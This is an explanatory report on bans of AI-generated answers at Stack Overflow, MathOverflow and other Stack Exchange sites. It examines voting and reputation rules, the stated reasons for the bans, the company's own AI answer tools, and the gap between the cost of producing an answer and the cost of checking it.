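# Bans on AI answers at expert Q&A sites and the cost of checking answers

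## How expert question-and-answer sites check what is posted

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask one another questions and vote on the answers, which stay public for others with the same problem. In early December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, users were flooding the site with the chatbot's output, and Stack Overflow banned such answers. According to *AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow* (2022), the moderators complained that the answers "have a high rate of being incorrect". MathOverflow, a similar site for research mathematicians, and other sites on the same network followed with their own rules.

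The main argument for the bans is that checking an answer can take more time and skill than producing it, a difference called the cost gap. A chatbot writes an answer in seconds, and the answer usually looks right, but it takes someone who knows the subject to establish whether it is. How much damage the cost gap does depends on who checks the answers, when they check them, and what they get in return.

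### The parts of a site

Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky founded Stack Overflow in 2008. The company that grew out of it, Stack Exchange, Inc., now also calls itself Stack Overflow and has belonged to the technology investor Prosus since 2021. It runs a network of 173 sites on one software platform, with over 100 million visitors a month, according to *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025), a study of the network's volunteers based on their public discussions and on 14 interviews. Stack Overflow is by far the largest of these sites, which also include Ask Ubuntu and English Language & Usage.

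Each page holds one question with its answers underneath. Stack Overflow's users have traditionally closed questions that were broad or invited opinion, though Stack Overflow (2026) announced in its March recap that everyone could now post open-ended questions too. Readers vote each answer up or down. An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and higher-scoring answers normally appear first. The person who asked can also mark one answer as accepted. A former moderator told Wu and colleagues that readers would have to get through a hundred posts on an ordinary forum, but here "it's always the top one or two that answer your question".

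Votes also change each user's reputation, which Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?* defines as "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you". Stack Exchange's *How does reputation work* lists the point rules. Every account starts with one point. An upvote on a post earns its author 10 points, an accepted answer earns 15, and a downvote takes away 2. A user who downvotes an answer also loses a point. Upvotes and approved edits can earn a user at most 200 points a day, and nobody can fall below one point.

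Reputation opens up the tools for checking other people's work. An older privilege table from Stack Exchange gives these thresholds for an established site:

| Reputation | What a user may do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ask and answer |
| 15 | Vote up; flag a post |
| 50 | Comment on anyone's post |
| 125 | Vote down |
| 500 | Review newcomers' first posts and late answers |
| 2,000 | Edit others' posts without approval; review low-quality posts |
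| 3,000 | Vote to close questions |
| 10,000 | See deleted posts and use further moderation tools |
| 20,000 | Vote to delete answers with a negative score |

The lower thresholds may have changed since then. Stack Overflow (2026) lists wider access to voting and comments among the past year's changes. Volunteers have not always welcomed such changes. When the company once proposed letting people vote without any reputation, members told Wu and colleagues that the threshold kept inexperienced users from ranking the answers.

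A flag is a report that a post needs attention. Some posts go into a review queue, a list that experienced users work through one item at a time. Harder cases go to moderators, who are volunteers elected by the site's users. A candidate needs 300 points (3,000 on Stack Overflow), and users with 150 points may vote. Moderators can act alone where ordinary users need several votes, and they can delete posts or suspend accounts. Community managers, who are company staff, mediate between the company and the volunteers.

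Every site also has a meta site, where users debate the main site's rules in the same format of questions, answers and votes. Rules can therefore differ between sites. Interpersonal Skills has strict rules on comments, for example, and Science Fiction & Fantasy has one against flooding the front page. The rules on chatbots came about in the same way. There was never a network-wide ban, a participant explained in *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a 2023 thread on the Python programming language's forum. Individual sites discussed the matter on their own meta sites, and many followed Stack Overflow's lead. The company keeps a code of conduct for the whole network and an agreement that binds all moderators, which gave it leverage when it later disagreed with them.

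### One answer, from posting to settled score

Suppose a programmer has a table of customer orders and asks how to keep only the latest order for each customer. A newcomer with one point of reputation posts six lines of code and a short explanation. The answer is public at once. (A few "protected" questions require 10 points earned on the site; the rest require nothing.)

The asker reads the answer first. She has the strongest reason to check it but may be the least able to, since she had to ask. She can still run the code, and when it works on her data she accepts the answer, which earns the newcomer 15 points and her 2. Over the next weeks, three people find the answer through a search engine, try the code and vote the answer up because it works for them too, which brings the newcomer's total to 46 points.

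Because this is a newcomer's first post, it may also appear in a review queue. The reviewer has at least 500 points but may have earned them in any subject on the site. He can see that the post is a real attempt at an answer and not spam, but he may not be able to tell whether the code is correct.

Then someone who works with such data every day notices a fault: the code silently drops any customer who placed two orders on the same date. She explains this in a comment and votes the answer down, and four others read the comment and do the same. The answer now has 3 votes up and 5 down, for a score of −2. The five people who voted it down lose a point each. The newcomer loses 10 points but is left with 36, which is 35 more than before posting the faulty answer.

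An answer with *u* upvotes and *d* downvotes has a score of *u* − *d*, but it earns its author 10*u* − 2*d* points, leaving aside acceptance and the daily limit. The author gains points as long as the answer has fewer than five downvotes for each upvote. A new account can do slightly better, because its total cannot fall below one point. A newcomer who receives a downvote and then an upvote ends with 11 points, compared with 9 if the upvote comes first. Deleting the answer can remove the points, but only if somebody notices the fault and acts on it.

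A small penalty for wrong answers suits a site that is short of answers, because people are willing to try and readers can sort the results afterwards by voting. It is less clear how well the votes separate good answers from bad ones. A vote from a reader whose program happened to run counts as much as one from a specialist who read the code line by line, and some faults do not show when a program runs. Researchers at the University of Maryland found that Android developers who relied only on Stack Overflow tended to write less secure code than those who used only the official documentation. A high score is decent evidence that an answer worked for the people who tried it, but much weaker evidence about anything they did not test.

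### Unpaid checking and the pace of writing

Users earn reputation points for writing but almost none for checking. A reader who spends an hour confirming that an answer is right, and then votes for it, receives no points. If she finds that the answer is wrong and downvotes it, she loses one. The exceptions are the 2 points an asker gets for accepting an answer and the 2 points a user gets for each approved suggested edit, up to a lifetime total of 1,000 points from edits. The most trusted users can no longer earn points for edits, because their edits don't need approval. Moderation work earns badges but no money, and even the elected moderators are unpaid.

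Few users have ever had the stronger tools. In August 2012 Stack Overflow had 1.3 million registered users, of whom 443,000 had answered at least one question and only about 6,000 had more than 5,000 points. A former community manager complained to Wu and colleagues that the company had left volunteers with a system that may have worked ten years earlier, when the site was much smaller. When moderators stopped work in June 2023, queues and spam built up quickly, especially on the large sites.

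The arrangement still lasted for more than a decade. In 2011 users answered 92% of Stack Overflow's questions, and the median wait was 11 minutes. The first person to answer tended to get the most votes, which rewarded speed, and the software did little to slow anyone down. New accounts face tighter limits on how often they can post, but most of those limits end at 10 points, which a single upvote provides.

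The main limit on the number of answers was the work of writing them. To produce even a bad answer to the question about customer orders, a person had to read the question, know enough of the programming language to attempt a reply, and type it out. Most people rarely did this. In a 2013 study, 65% of users had answered only one question and 8% had answered more than five. Wrong answers arrived only as fast as people could write them, and many of those people could also read and vote on others' answers, so the number of checkers grew roughly in step with the number of answers. This balance depended on answers taking effort to write, and no site rule guaranteed it.

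### MathOverflow

MathOverflow uses the same software but is meant for questions that come up in current mathematical research. A group of graduate students at Berkeley started it in 2009. MathOverflow's *What topics can I ask about here?* lists professional mathematicians, graduate students and undergraduates involved in research as the intended audience, and sends everybody else to a separate site, Mathematics Stack Exchange. It asks users to behave as they would in a large seminar and encourages them to post under their real names, so employers can see a job applicant's careless answers.

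MathOverflow's *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence* describes the site's questions as "non-trivial even for high-level experts". An asker on Stack Overflow can usually run the code she receives, but there is normally no such quick test for a proof sketch, so somebody has to follow the argument. In a narrow field, only a handful of people may be able to do that with confidence, and none of them is obliged to.

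The voting rules do not reflect this. Anyone with 200 points on one site in the network gets a 100-point bonus on every other site where they have an account. Under the older thresholds, a regular on Science Fiction & Fantasy could therefore join MathOverflow with enough reputation to upvote a proof, though not to downvote it. In practice, the site's seminar-like etiquette probably does more than the software to keep outsiders from voting on things they cannot follow.

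MathOverflow's help page also states that the site "is not for asking people to check" their own or other people's work. It describes a good exchange as one in which an expert can set a stuck researcher right with very little effort. The rule limits demands on experts' attention, the scarcest resource on the site. Someone who posts a machine-generated answer without being able to vouch for it gets around the rule, because readers then have to do checking that users aren't allowed to request.

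MathOverflow also has its own governance. According to *Who owns MathOverflow?*, a post on its meta site, an independent nonprofit corporation holds the name and web address, and Stack Exchange, Inc. operates the site under an agreement of June 2013. A "jump ship" clause lets the nonprofit ask for the complete database, which the company must hand over within 30 days and then stop using. One of the people involved wrote under the post that nothing explicit settled whether company staff could overrule the site's moderators, though there was an informal understanding that MathOverflow would want to leave if staff moderated inappropriately. According to a later discussion on the meta site, the nonprofit's board consisted of the six moderators at the time and two others, Anton Geraschenko and Ravi Vakil. The people who delete posts on MathOverflow are therefore largely the same people who could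 move the site elsewhere, which no Stack Overflow moderator can do.

Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, has proposed on MathOverflow's meta site that answers be allowed to include numerical results from an AI system if somebody has verified them. MathOverflow's *Newest Questions* lists the proposal with a score of 41.

### Language models, and a short chronology

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It writes a reply to a prompt by making that prediction repeatedly. As MathOverflow notes, the reply can sound plausible even when it is completely wrong, because the training teaches the model to imitate the way people write.

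- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model.
- **Early December 2022:** Stack Overflow bans machine-generated answers, at first as a temporary measure.
- **5 June 2023:** Volunteers across the network launch a strike petition over the company's new AI policy; the strike ends on 2 August.
- **24 February 2026:** Stack Overflow (2026) opens a test version of its redesigned site.
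- **29 July 2026:** The ban is still in force, and Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) extends it to rewording one's own answer with AI.
- **September 2026:** Stack Overflow receives 969 new questions, against 109,120 in November 2022, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*.

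## What the bans say and the reasons they give

The moderators who banned ChatGPT's answers on 5 December 2022 explained themselves in a short post on Stack Overflow's meta site. In the current version, dated 29 July 2026, Stack Overflow's moderators make five claims:

1. Machine-generated answers are very easy to produce.
2. They usually look as if they might be good.
3. They are often wrong.
4. Finding out that one is wrong often takes a detailed read by somebody with significant expertise in the subject.
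5. Many of the people who post them lack the expertise or the willingness to check them first.

The moderators add that thousands of these answers had swamped the volunteers who look after quality. They say the site therefore had to reduce the number of such posts and deal quickly with the rest, "which means dealing with users, rather than individual posts". If the moderators believe a user has posted a language model's output, that user faces sanctions "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable".

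The five claims support the bans mainly in combination. If the answers took an hour each to write, there would be few of them. If they looked bad, any reader could vote them down. If they were nearly always right, the site could leave most of them unread with little harm. If running the code immediately exposed the errors, finding them would not take an expert. And if posters checked the answers first, volunteers would have much less checking to do.

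Punishing users for where a post came from goes a step further. Suppose someone posts 30 answers in an afternoon, on databases, phone apps and web servers. Under a quality rule, which removes posts because they are wrong or poor, people have to read all 30, and this probably takes several people because few know all those subjects. Under an origin rule, which removes posts because of how the user produced them, a moderator can judge the user once and delete all 30. If 12 of the answers were correct, the site loses those too. The moderators openly accept that loss. But it is only worthwhile if telling where an answer came from is easier than telling whether it is right, and they do not argue for that in the post.

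The bans also make no exception for careful users, such as an expert who asks a chatbot for a draft, tests it and corrects it, even though the complaints behind the bans are not about such users. This is probably because a moderator sees only the finished post. A user can claim to have checked the answer, but the only sure way to confirm it is to check it again.

### How a temporary rule became permanent

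The moderators who happened to be on the site the weekend after ChatGPT's release wrote the rule. They felt they had no right to bind everyone for good, but that they had a duty to keep the site working while users discussed it. So they consulted the company and called the rule temporary, which also gave the company time to consider a policy for the whole network. The company then left the decision to each site. On Stack Overflow, votes on the post showed what the moderators call "an overwhelming consensus" for the ban, and it stayed. People who vote on a meta site are likely to be regulars, including many who check answers, so the votes are weaker evidence of what askers wanted. The moderators later locked the comments under the policy after deleting more than 300.

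Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes a passage from the original 2022 ban, which was about ChatGPT. The current text covers all generative AI. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT posts for incorrect content* reported in 2022 that the ban applied everywhere except the "about me" texts in user profiles, which are still the only exception.

In 2022 the moderators wrote that recognising a bad answer took someone with "at least some" expertise, according to Spiria's *ChatGPT temporarily banned on Stack Overflow* (2022). The wording is now "significant" expertise. The change makes the gap in effort between writing an answer and checking it sound larger, but the moderators gave no measurement with either version.

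They have left unchanged other parts that no longer fit as well. The passage about thousands of answers swamping the volunteers remains, although by September 2026 the site was receiving fewer than a thousand new questions a month. The claim about error rates dates from ChatGPT's first week. The July 2026 policy largely repeats the argument of December 2022.

The current policy also forbids users from having AI "reword" answers they wrote themselves. The November 2025 version of Stack Overflow's help page defines the forbidden content as anything created "in part or in whole" with a tool that writes responses to prompts. Moderators will probably delete such a post, along with any reputation it earned, and may suspend a user who keeps posting them.

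The five claims give this part of the ban much less support. A programmer who works out a fix and then asks a chatbot to tidy the English has supplied the substance and can vouch for it. There are still practical reasons to forbid this. The tidied text may read just like a chatbot's own answer, so moderators would be unable to tell the two apart. The tool may also change the content along with the wording, a risk mentioned on the help page of Server Fault, the network's site for system administrators. The rule probably most disadvantages people who know their subject but have difficulty writing in English.

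### MathOverflow's line between mathematics and language

In the latest dated version of its help page, from October 2025, MathOverflow lets users have a model translate their text or polish the grammar if they disclose it, but warns that a post may be deleted if its "mathematical component" comes from AI. A mathematician who proves a lemma in French could therefore post a model's English translation with a note saying so. The same post would probably break Stack Overflow's rule. Frequent posts of this kind within a short time can count as disruption on MathOverflow, even if the user discloses the help.

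The page gives several reasons for keeping AI out of the mathematics. One is that AI cannot answer the site's usual questions "to any degree of consistency". That claim was about the models of the time, and it is much weaker now. In *Care for a little more AI?* (August 2026), Hugo Duminil-Copin, a professor of mathematics in Geneva, wrote that frontier models were "far better than I am in many mathematical tasks". His example was their encyclopedic knowledge of his field, which is not the same as answering research questions reliably. But by then AI-generated proofs were multiplying so fast that he was asking whether mathematicians should welcome them.

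Another reason, which doesn't depend on how good the models are, is that askers probably have access to the same AI services as everybody else. According to the page, they come to MathOverflow "because they want feedback from an actual expert".

According to the page, users should also provide only mathematics "that they themselves are capable of providing". That would exclude a correct proof from a user who had checked every line but could not have found it. Terence Tao's proposal to allow verified numerical results from AI would loosen this condition, because the test would be whether someone had checked the content rather than whether the user could have produced it.

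### Disclosure at Server Fault, quality at Physics

Server Fault at first banned AI answers outright. In *ChatGPT answers not permitted*, a moderator announced that answers from ChatGPT and similar tools would lead to deletions and suspensions, and added that the moderators did not have much time to investigate suspicious posts. *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts* recounts that in 2023 the company told moderators across the network to stop acting against posts merely because they seemed to be AI-generated. That order led to the moderators' strike.

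By November 2025, Server Fault allowed AI-generated content provided that users identify which parts of a post came from a tool and name the tool. Moderators will probably delete AI content without this disclosure. The stated purpose is to let readers decide how relevant the material is to them, or whether to read it at all.

Disclosure lets honest users share useful AI answers, and the site doesn't have to delete correct answers just because a model wrote them. But it doesn't make an answer easier to check. A reader who sees the label learns that the answer may be wrong, but not whether it is. The rule also relies on users' honesty, and if Stack Overflow's moderators are right, many people who post chatbot output don't read it critically.

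On the Physics site, a moderator who posts as rob argued that no special rule was necessary. He compared chatbot answers with homework-type questions, which the site rejects whether or not they come from a real assignment. Similarly, he wrote that obvious chatbot output is "a big red flag for low-quality content", and that moderators can reject it for its low quality. He was still willing to have the site's help page strongly discourage such posts.

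A quality rule has two advantages: the site keeps every correct answer, and nobody has to prove who wrote what. The comparison with homework is limited, however, because readers can recognise a homework question on sight, while the complaint on Stack Overflow was about answers whose faults were not obvious. A rule against obvious garbage leaves those answers up until an expert spots the faults.

The sites' sizes probably explain some of the disagreement. When the company ran an experiment in early 2025, Stack Overflow was receiving about 1,200 questions a day and the second-busiest site, Mathematics, about 155, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*. Physics was even smaller. Regulars on a site that small can hope to read much of what is posted, which the volunteers on Stack Overflow could not do in 2022.

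### Which reasons depend on models being wrong

The help pages of Stack Overflow, MathOverflow and Server Fault share whole paragraphs. Moderators can edit their own site's page, as rob pointed out, so the differences between the pages are better evidence of what a site's volunteers think than the shared text. The table lists the main reasons given in the help pages and in Stack Overflow's policy, and how each would be affected if models were reliably accurate.

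| Reason | Site | If models were reliably accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are often wrong | Stack Overflow | Fails |
| Models cannot answer research-level questions consistently | MathOverflow | Fails |
| Models overlook important factors or invent facts | All three | Fails |
| Cited sources may be irrelevant or may not exist | Stack Overflow, Server Fault | Fails |
| The original authors may not get credit | Server Fault | Remains |
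| Askers expect a human to have written and vetted the answer | All three | Fails in part |
| Askers can consult a model themselves | All three | Remains |
| Askers want an actual expert's feedback | MathOverflow | Remains |
| Users should post only mathematics they could provide themselves | MathOverflow | Remains |
| Posting in bulk disrupts the site | MathOverflow, Server Fault | Remains |

The help pages justify the expectation of a human answer mainly by accuracy, saying that human vetting "ensures that the answer is factual, relevant, and complete". If a model met that standard by itself, this reason for vetting would no longer apply. MathOverflow's additional point about wanting an expert's feedback would hold up better. A researcher may want to know how a specialist thinks about a problem, or may hope to find a collaborator, and a correct answer from a machine provides neither.

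One attribution problem is that models cite papers that don't exist, an error better models will make less often. Another is that a model trained on millions of posts can give a correct answer and still not identify the people whose posts it learned from. Server Fault's help page raises this second problem directly, while MathOverflow's leaves out the whole paragraph on models' poor citations.

The argument from redundancy becomes stronger as models improve, because an asker with a good chatbot has less need for someone else to paste in its reply. But it has two weaknesses. First, people do not all have the same models. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a statement on how AI companies should publish mathematical results, complains that some of them test advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. An answer from such a model would not be redundant. Second,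 if a specialist has tested a chatbot's answer before posting it, the asker gets something the chatbot alone could not give her, so redundancy is a good argument only against output that nobody competent has checked.

MathOverflow's condition on what users may post resembles a wider norm in mathematics. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, whose recommendations draw on more than 600 survey replies, describes the norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The paper is describing research papers, but the norm also suits a site where readers ask follow-up questions in the comments, because a user who posts a correct proof without understanding it cannot answer those questions.

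If AI answers became more accurate, the five claims of December 2022 would be weaker, because leaving an answer unchecked would do less harm, even though checking it would be no quicker. A site that still kept its ban would have to defend it mostly on other grounds, such as credit for authors or the wish to keep a place where people answer one another.

### The company's own AI answers

While the volunteers kept their ban, the company built tools that answer questions with AI. Stack Overflow's *Answer Assistant* (2025) describes an experiment the company announced in February 2025, in which a model drafted answers that stayed hidden until users had verified and edited them. The experiment started on the sites for Arts and Crafts, Raspberry Pi and User Experience, according to DevClass, and only sites whose moderators agreed took part. Users with at least 50 points could approve an answer,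 which then appeared under a bot's name.

This design deals with part of the problem, because answers are checked before publication and the sites could limit which questions received AI answers. Volunteers still had to do the checking, and a new user can reach 50 points with five upvotes. One user complained on a meta site that the bot "violates all main points" of the company's AI policy. The complaint had 19 votes and no answers in the listing on Stack Exchange's *Questions tagged [policy]*. By July 2025, Stack Overflow's *Answer Assistant* page described the experiment in the past tense.

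A second tool, the chatbot AI Assist, went further. Stack Overflow (2025) released a limited test version in June, in which a general-purpose model wrote the replies and a sidebar showed related posts. Users objected that these posts often had little to do with the reply, and the company acknowledged their concerns about attribution. It updated AI Assist substantially in September and put it on its home page on 2 December 2025.

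Stack Overflow (2025) explained on its blog how the new version works. The software first searches the network for existing answers and shows the best matches, crediting their authors. A language model "audits" these for completeness, structure and alternatives, and adds its own material if necessary. If the search finds nothing suitable, the model answers on its own.

The announcement on the meta site had a score of −363 in a later copy of Stack Overflow (2025). One commenter asked whether the rule was now "a ban on everyone else's AI". Another had asked AI Assist how to turn it off, and the chatbot replied with the site's rule against generative AI. The jokes reflected a serious objection, that Stack Overflow's reasons for the ban, if they are good ones, also apply to its own chatbot. The site's help page says that askers expect a human answer, that there is no sense in providing an AI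 answer on the site, and that models cannot cite sources to the network's standards.

The company's defence is that AI Assist is a way of finding human answers. In the thread under Stack Overflow (2025), which announced the December version, staff wrote that the tool was meant to improve "search & discovery", not to compete with general chatbots. On the company's podcast, product manager Ash Zade described its replies as "human content augmented by AI content", and the blog post lists attribution and human-validated answers among the "non-negotiables". Staff also argued that the mood on the meta site did not reflect how people used the tool, which had attracted more than 285,000 visitors by December. Neither the votes nor the visits show much about what users in general think of the tool, since people who dislike a feature are more likely to vote against it and people who like it are more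 likely to come back.

The defence does show that the company is not breaking the ban, because the ban covers what users post and AI Assist replies in a separate chat. Its replies do not appear among the public answers to a question, so they add nothing to the volunteers' queues, and the argument about swamped volunteers does not apply.

It does much less to address the other reasons. One user asked AI Assist how to attach a function to a single instance of a class in Python. The tool returned code without a source, though the user found identical code in the accepted answer to a 14-year-old question on Stack Overflow. Staff replied that the search had found nothing relevant. Elsewhere in the thread, they confirmed that the company credits only the posts it retrieves, and that it could not credit sources for a model's own output until models could supply them. The help page gives much the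 same failure to credit sources as a reason for the ban.

Errors are a problem in the chat too. Under a public answer, a specialist may eventually point out that the code drops some customers' orders, but normally only the asker reads a private chat. The person who needed help with the question therefore has to judge the reply alone.

Volunteers wrote the ban and enforce it, while the company created the chatbot, AI Assist, and decides what goes on the home page. Staff said they had no plans to let users switch AI Assist off. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (2026), a study of how contributors reacted to the company's AI announcements, identifies disputes over attribution, compensation, autonomy, trust and representation.

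## The cost of producing an answer and the cost of checking it

The generation cost of an answer is the time, skill and money needed to produce it, and its verification cost is the same resources needed to establish whether it is correct. When a user pastes a question into a chatbot and posts the reply, the generation cost is perhaps a minute of work and usually no money. The public can use ChatGPT for free, according to a footnote to Stack Overflow's ban. If the user tests the reply before posting it, that work counts as verification, even though readers can't tell that anyone did it.

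For people who do pay, the price of an answer depends on how one measures it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest model that reached a fixed test score. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked what buyers paid and found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models write far more intermediate reasoning and companies charge by the amount of text. By either measure, an answer of the length people post on Stack Overflow costs little compared with a quarter of an hour of a specialist's time.

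### What counts as checking

Checking an answer takes more than reading it. The six lines of code for the table of customer orders take a minute to read, and it's clear what the author was trying to do. But the code drops anyone who ordered twice on the same date, and a reader has to think of that case to notice this, because the answer never mentions it.

Checking an answer also differs from solving the problem again. A specialist could probably write her own code for the orders in five minutes, but many different programs are correct, so she can't use hers to check the posted one until she runs both on the same data. The difference is greater with proofs. A mathematician who proves a lemma herself knows that it is true, but not whether the posted argument is valid. Solving the problem again is a complete check mainly when the question has a single right answer, such as a number, that anyone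 can compare at a glance.

Finding out who wrote an answer is a separate task from checking whether it is correct. Knowing that a chatbot wrote an answer gives a moderator reason to doubt it, but does not show that it contains a mistake.

The effort needed to check an answer also depends on whether the answer is right. One failing example is enough to show that a piece of code is wrong, but confirming that it is correct requires considering every kind of data it might receive. The checker doesn't know beforehand how much work the check will take.

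### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

A sudoku may take an adult an hour to solve, but a child can check the solution in a few minutes by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed digits are still in place. Factorisation is a more extreme case. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking somebody to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying them.

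In both cases the question states every condition a right answer must meet, and the checker can test each one without knowing how anyone found the answer. These problems are slow to solve because the solver has to search through possible answers, and the checker can skip that search.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of how the effort of checking an answer compares with the effort of producing it. Checking takes much less work for a sudoku, or for a question that requires searching hundreds of websites. The two take about the same effort for adding two 900-digit numbers, or for some data-processing programs, where following another person's code takes as long as writing one's own. Some claims are harder to check than to propose. Anyone can recommend eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether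 the diet is good for people in general.

The code for the customer orders is a small data-processing program. If Wei is right about such programs, checking an answer to a question like this one took about as long as writing it when people wrote the answers. Chatbots have made the writing much quicker, but the checking still takes as long as it did before.

Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases can replace tedious reading of code. An asker on Stack Overflow who posts a small sample table and the output she wants has in effect written a test that readers can run on every answer. But the test would expose the fault with the customer orders only if her sample included two orders on the same date.

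*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same limitation in experiments on how AI models use checks. In a biology task about stretches of genetic sequence that could code for a protein, a wrong candidate could satisfy several quick conditions and fail only under a scan of a longer stretch. Running the code once on one's own data is likewise a useful check, but it rules out only some errors.

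### Why prose usually costs more

Unlike a sudoku grid, a written explanation usually leaves out some of what the checker needs. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, traces this problem in scientific papers to the way people write. An author has in mind a network of claims, each based on evidence, assumptions and other claims. To make the text readable, the author puts the claims in a single order, leaves out assumptions that seem obvious, and marks the connections with little more than a "therefore". The checker then has to find the main claims and the evidence for each, work out what the author assumed, and judge whether the evidence supports the claims.

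The answer about customer orders depends on an unstated assumption that nobody orders twice in a day, which its author may never have noticed making. A machine-generated answer may be even harder to check, because there may never have been a worked-out argument behind the text for the checker to recover, as Ma notes of AI-written papers.

An author organises an argument once, but every reader who wants to be sure of it has to check it again. When five people separately discover that the code in an answer is faulty, they have done the same work five times. A comment can spare later readers that work if they trust the person who wrote it. Ma proposes that researchers publish a map of their claims and evidence with each paper, which would take a little more work to produce but make the paper easier for every reader to check. In mathematics, formal verification takes this idea much further.

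In 2013, the programmer Alberto Brandolini made the much-quoted remark that refuting bullshit takes ten times as much energy as producing it. Refuting isn't quite the same as checking, because it can include persuading people who don't want to be persuaded, and it concerns only falsehoods, while a checker also spends time on correct answers. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* describes the remark as a general observation, not an empirical fact.

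*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since measured both costs in money. Seven language models wrote false or misleading news articles, and a software agent checked the articles with web searches. On average an article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, or 12.4 times as much. This is close to Brandolini's factor of ten, but probably by coincidence, because the ratio ranged from 3.6 for the most expensive model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 169 for the cheapest, Grok 4.1 Fast. Nearly all of that spread came from the cost of writing, since checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written the article.

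These prices are for news articles that models wrote on request to mislead. Programming answers may well be cheaper to check, since readers can often run the code. On the other hand, the checker in the experiment was itself a cheap machine. It had access only to public information and could not settle claims that needed an expert or unpublished data, so part of the 17.86 cents was spent on claims it left unresolved.

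### When a check is worth its cost

What a site should do with an answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right and what happens if it is wrong, so the ratio between the cost of producing it and the cost of checking it doesn't settle the question. The model below was made for this report, and its numbers are invented to show how the choice works.

An answer is right with probability *p*. A right answer is worth *b*, a wrong one that stays up does harm *h*, and a check costs *c*. All three are in minutes of an expert's time, so *b* = 10 means that a right answer is worth ten such minutes. The site can do one of three things:

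- **Refuse the answer**, which pays 0.
- **Post it unread**, which pays *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h* on average.
- **Check it perfectly** and post it only if it is right, which pays *pb* − *c* on average.

| Case | Refuse | Post unread | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5, *b* = 10, *h* = 20, *c* = 15 | **0** | −5 | −10 |
| The same, but *p* = 0.95 | 0 | **8.5** | −5.5 |
| *p* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.5 | **0** | −0.5 | −14.5 |
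| *p* = 0.5, *b* = 10, *h* = 20, *c* = 3 | 0 | −5 | **2** |

The top row resembles what Stack Overflow's moderators described in December 2022. In that row, half the answers are wrong and checking one takes more effort than a right answer is worth, so refusing all of them is the best of three poor options.

Higher accuracy leads to no checking in the second row, where the answers are right 95% of the time and the best choice is to post them unread. At 15 minutes a check, a checker finds an error every 30 minutes on average when half the answers are wrong, but only every five hours when one in 20 is wrong. Each error she finds prevents harm worth 20 minutes.

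The third row keeps the high accuracy but quantifies the help pages' argument that AI answers are redundant. The asker has the same AI, so a pasted reply is worth almost nothing to her, while a wrong one can still mislead other readers. Refusing is again best in the model, and stays best until the answers are more than about 97.5% accurate.

In the last row a check takes only three minutes, and checking is the best option. Checking is better than refusing when *p* is above *c*/*b*, and better than posting unread when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*h*. Both conditions can hold only if *c* is less than *bh*/(*b* + *h*), which is about 6.7 minutes when *b* is 10 and *h* is 20. With those values, a three-minute check is the best option whenever *p* is between 0.3 and 0.85, but a 15-minute check never is. Quicker checks, such as ready-made tests, widen the range of accuracy in which checking is worthwhile.

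### What the model leaves out

The assumption that checks are perfect is the most likely to mislead. Suppose a checker catches four in five wrong answers and never rejects a right one. In the last row of the table, a tenth of all answers would be wrong but still be posted. That loses 2 minutes on average, which cancels the whole gain. If the checker catches fewer than four in five, the site would do better to refuse everything. Real checkers also reject some correct answers, which makes checking even less worthwhile. An error that passes a check may do more harm than an unchecked one, because readers trust an answer more when someone has approved it.

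The stakes also depend on the number of readers. A public answer may have one reader or many thousands, but in principle a single careful check can serve them all. If *b* is 100 and *h* is 200, a 15-minute check of answers that are right half the time gains 35 minutes per answer, while posting them unread loses 50. This is the best case for a site like Stack Overflow, and it suggests that experts should spend their time on the pages that will have the most readers. But when an answer is posted, nobody knows how many readers it will have. Harm can also vary widely. Most faulty code annoys someone for an afternoon, but a security hole can do far more damage than an average harm of 20 minutes would suggest.

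In the model, *p* is also known and equal for every answer. In practice, an expert who has tested a chatbot's draft posts answers with a much higher *p* than a newcomer who pastes the output unchecked. Refusing answers also takes work, because moderators first have to recognise which ones to refuse.

Finally, the model adds up gains and losses as if they all went to one person. On a real site, the poster gets the points, a volunteer spends time checking the answer, and a stranger is harmed if the answer breaks their program. Posting an answer without reading it is therefore nearly always best for the poster, whether or not it is best for the site. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy on a similar conflict. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying the result depends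 on human time and stays high. It becomes "privately rational" for firms to use unverified output, because they keep the gains and other people share the risk. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often firms do this, but points and upvotes give a Stack Overflow user much the same incentive.

The three formulas leave out the effort of producing an answer because the site doesn't do that work. A faulty answer does the same harm whether it took a minute or a day to write. Making answers easier to write still hurts the site, because it increases the number of answers and removes a clue to who wrote them.

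### A thousand answers

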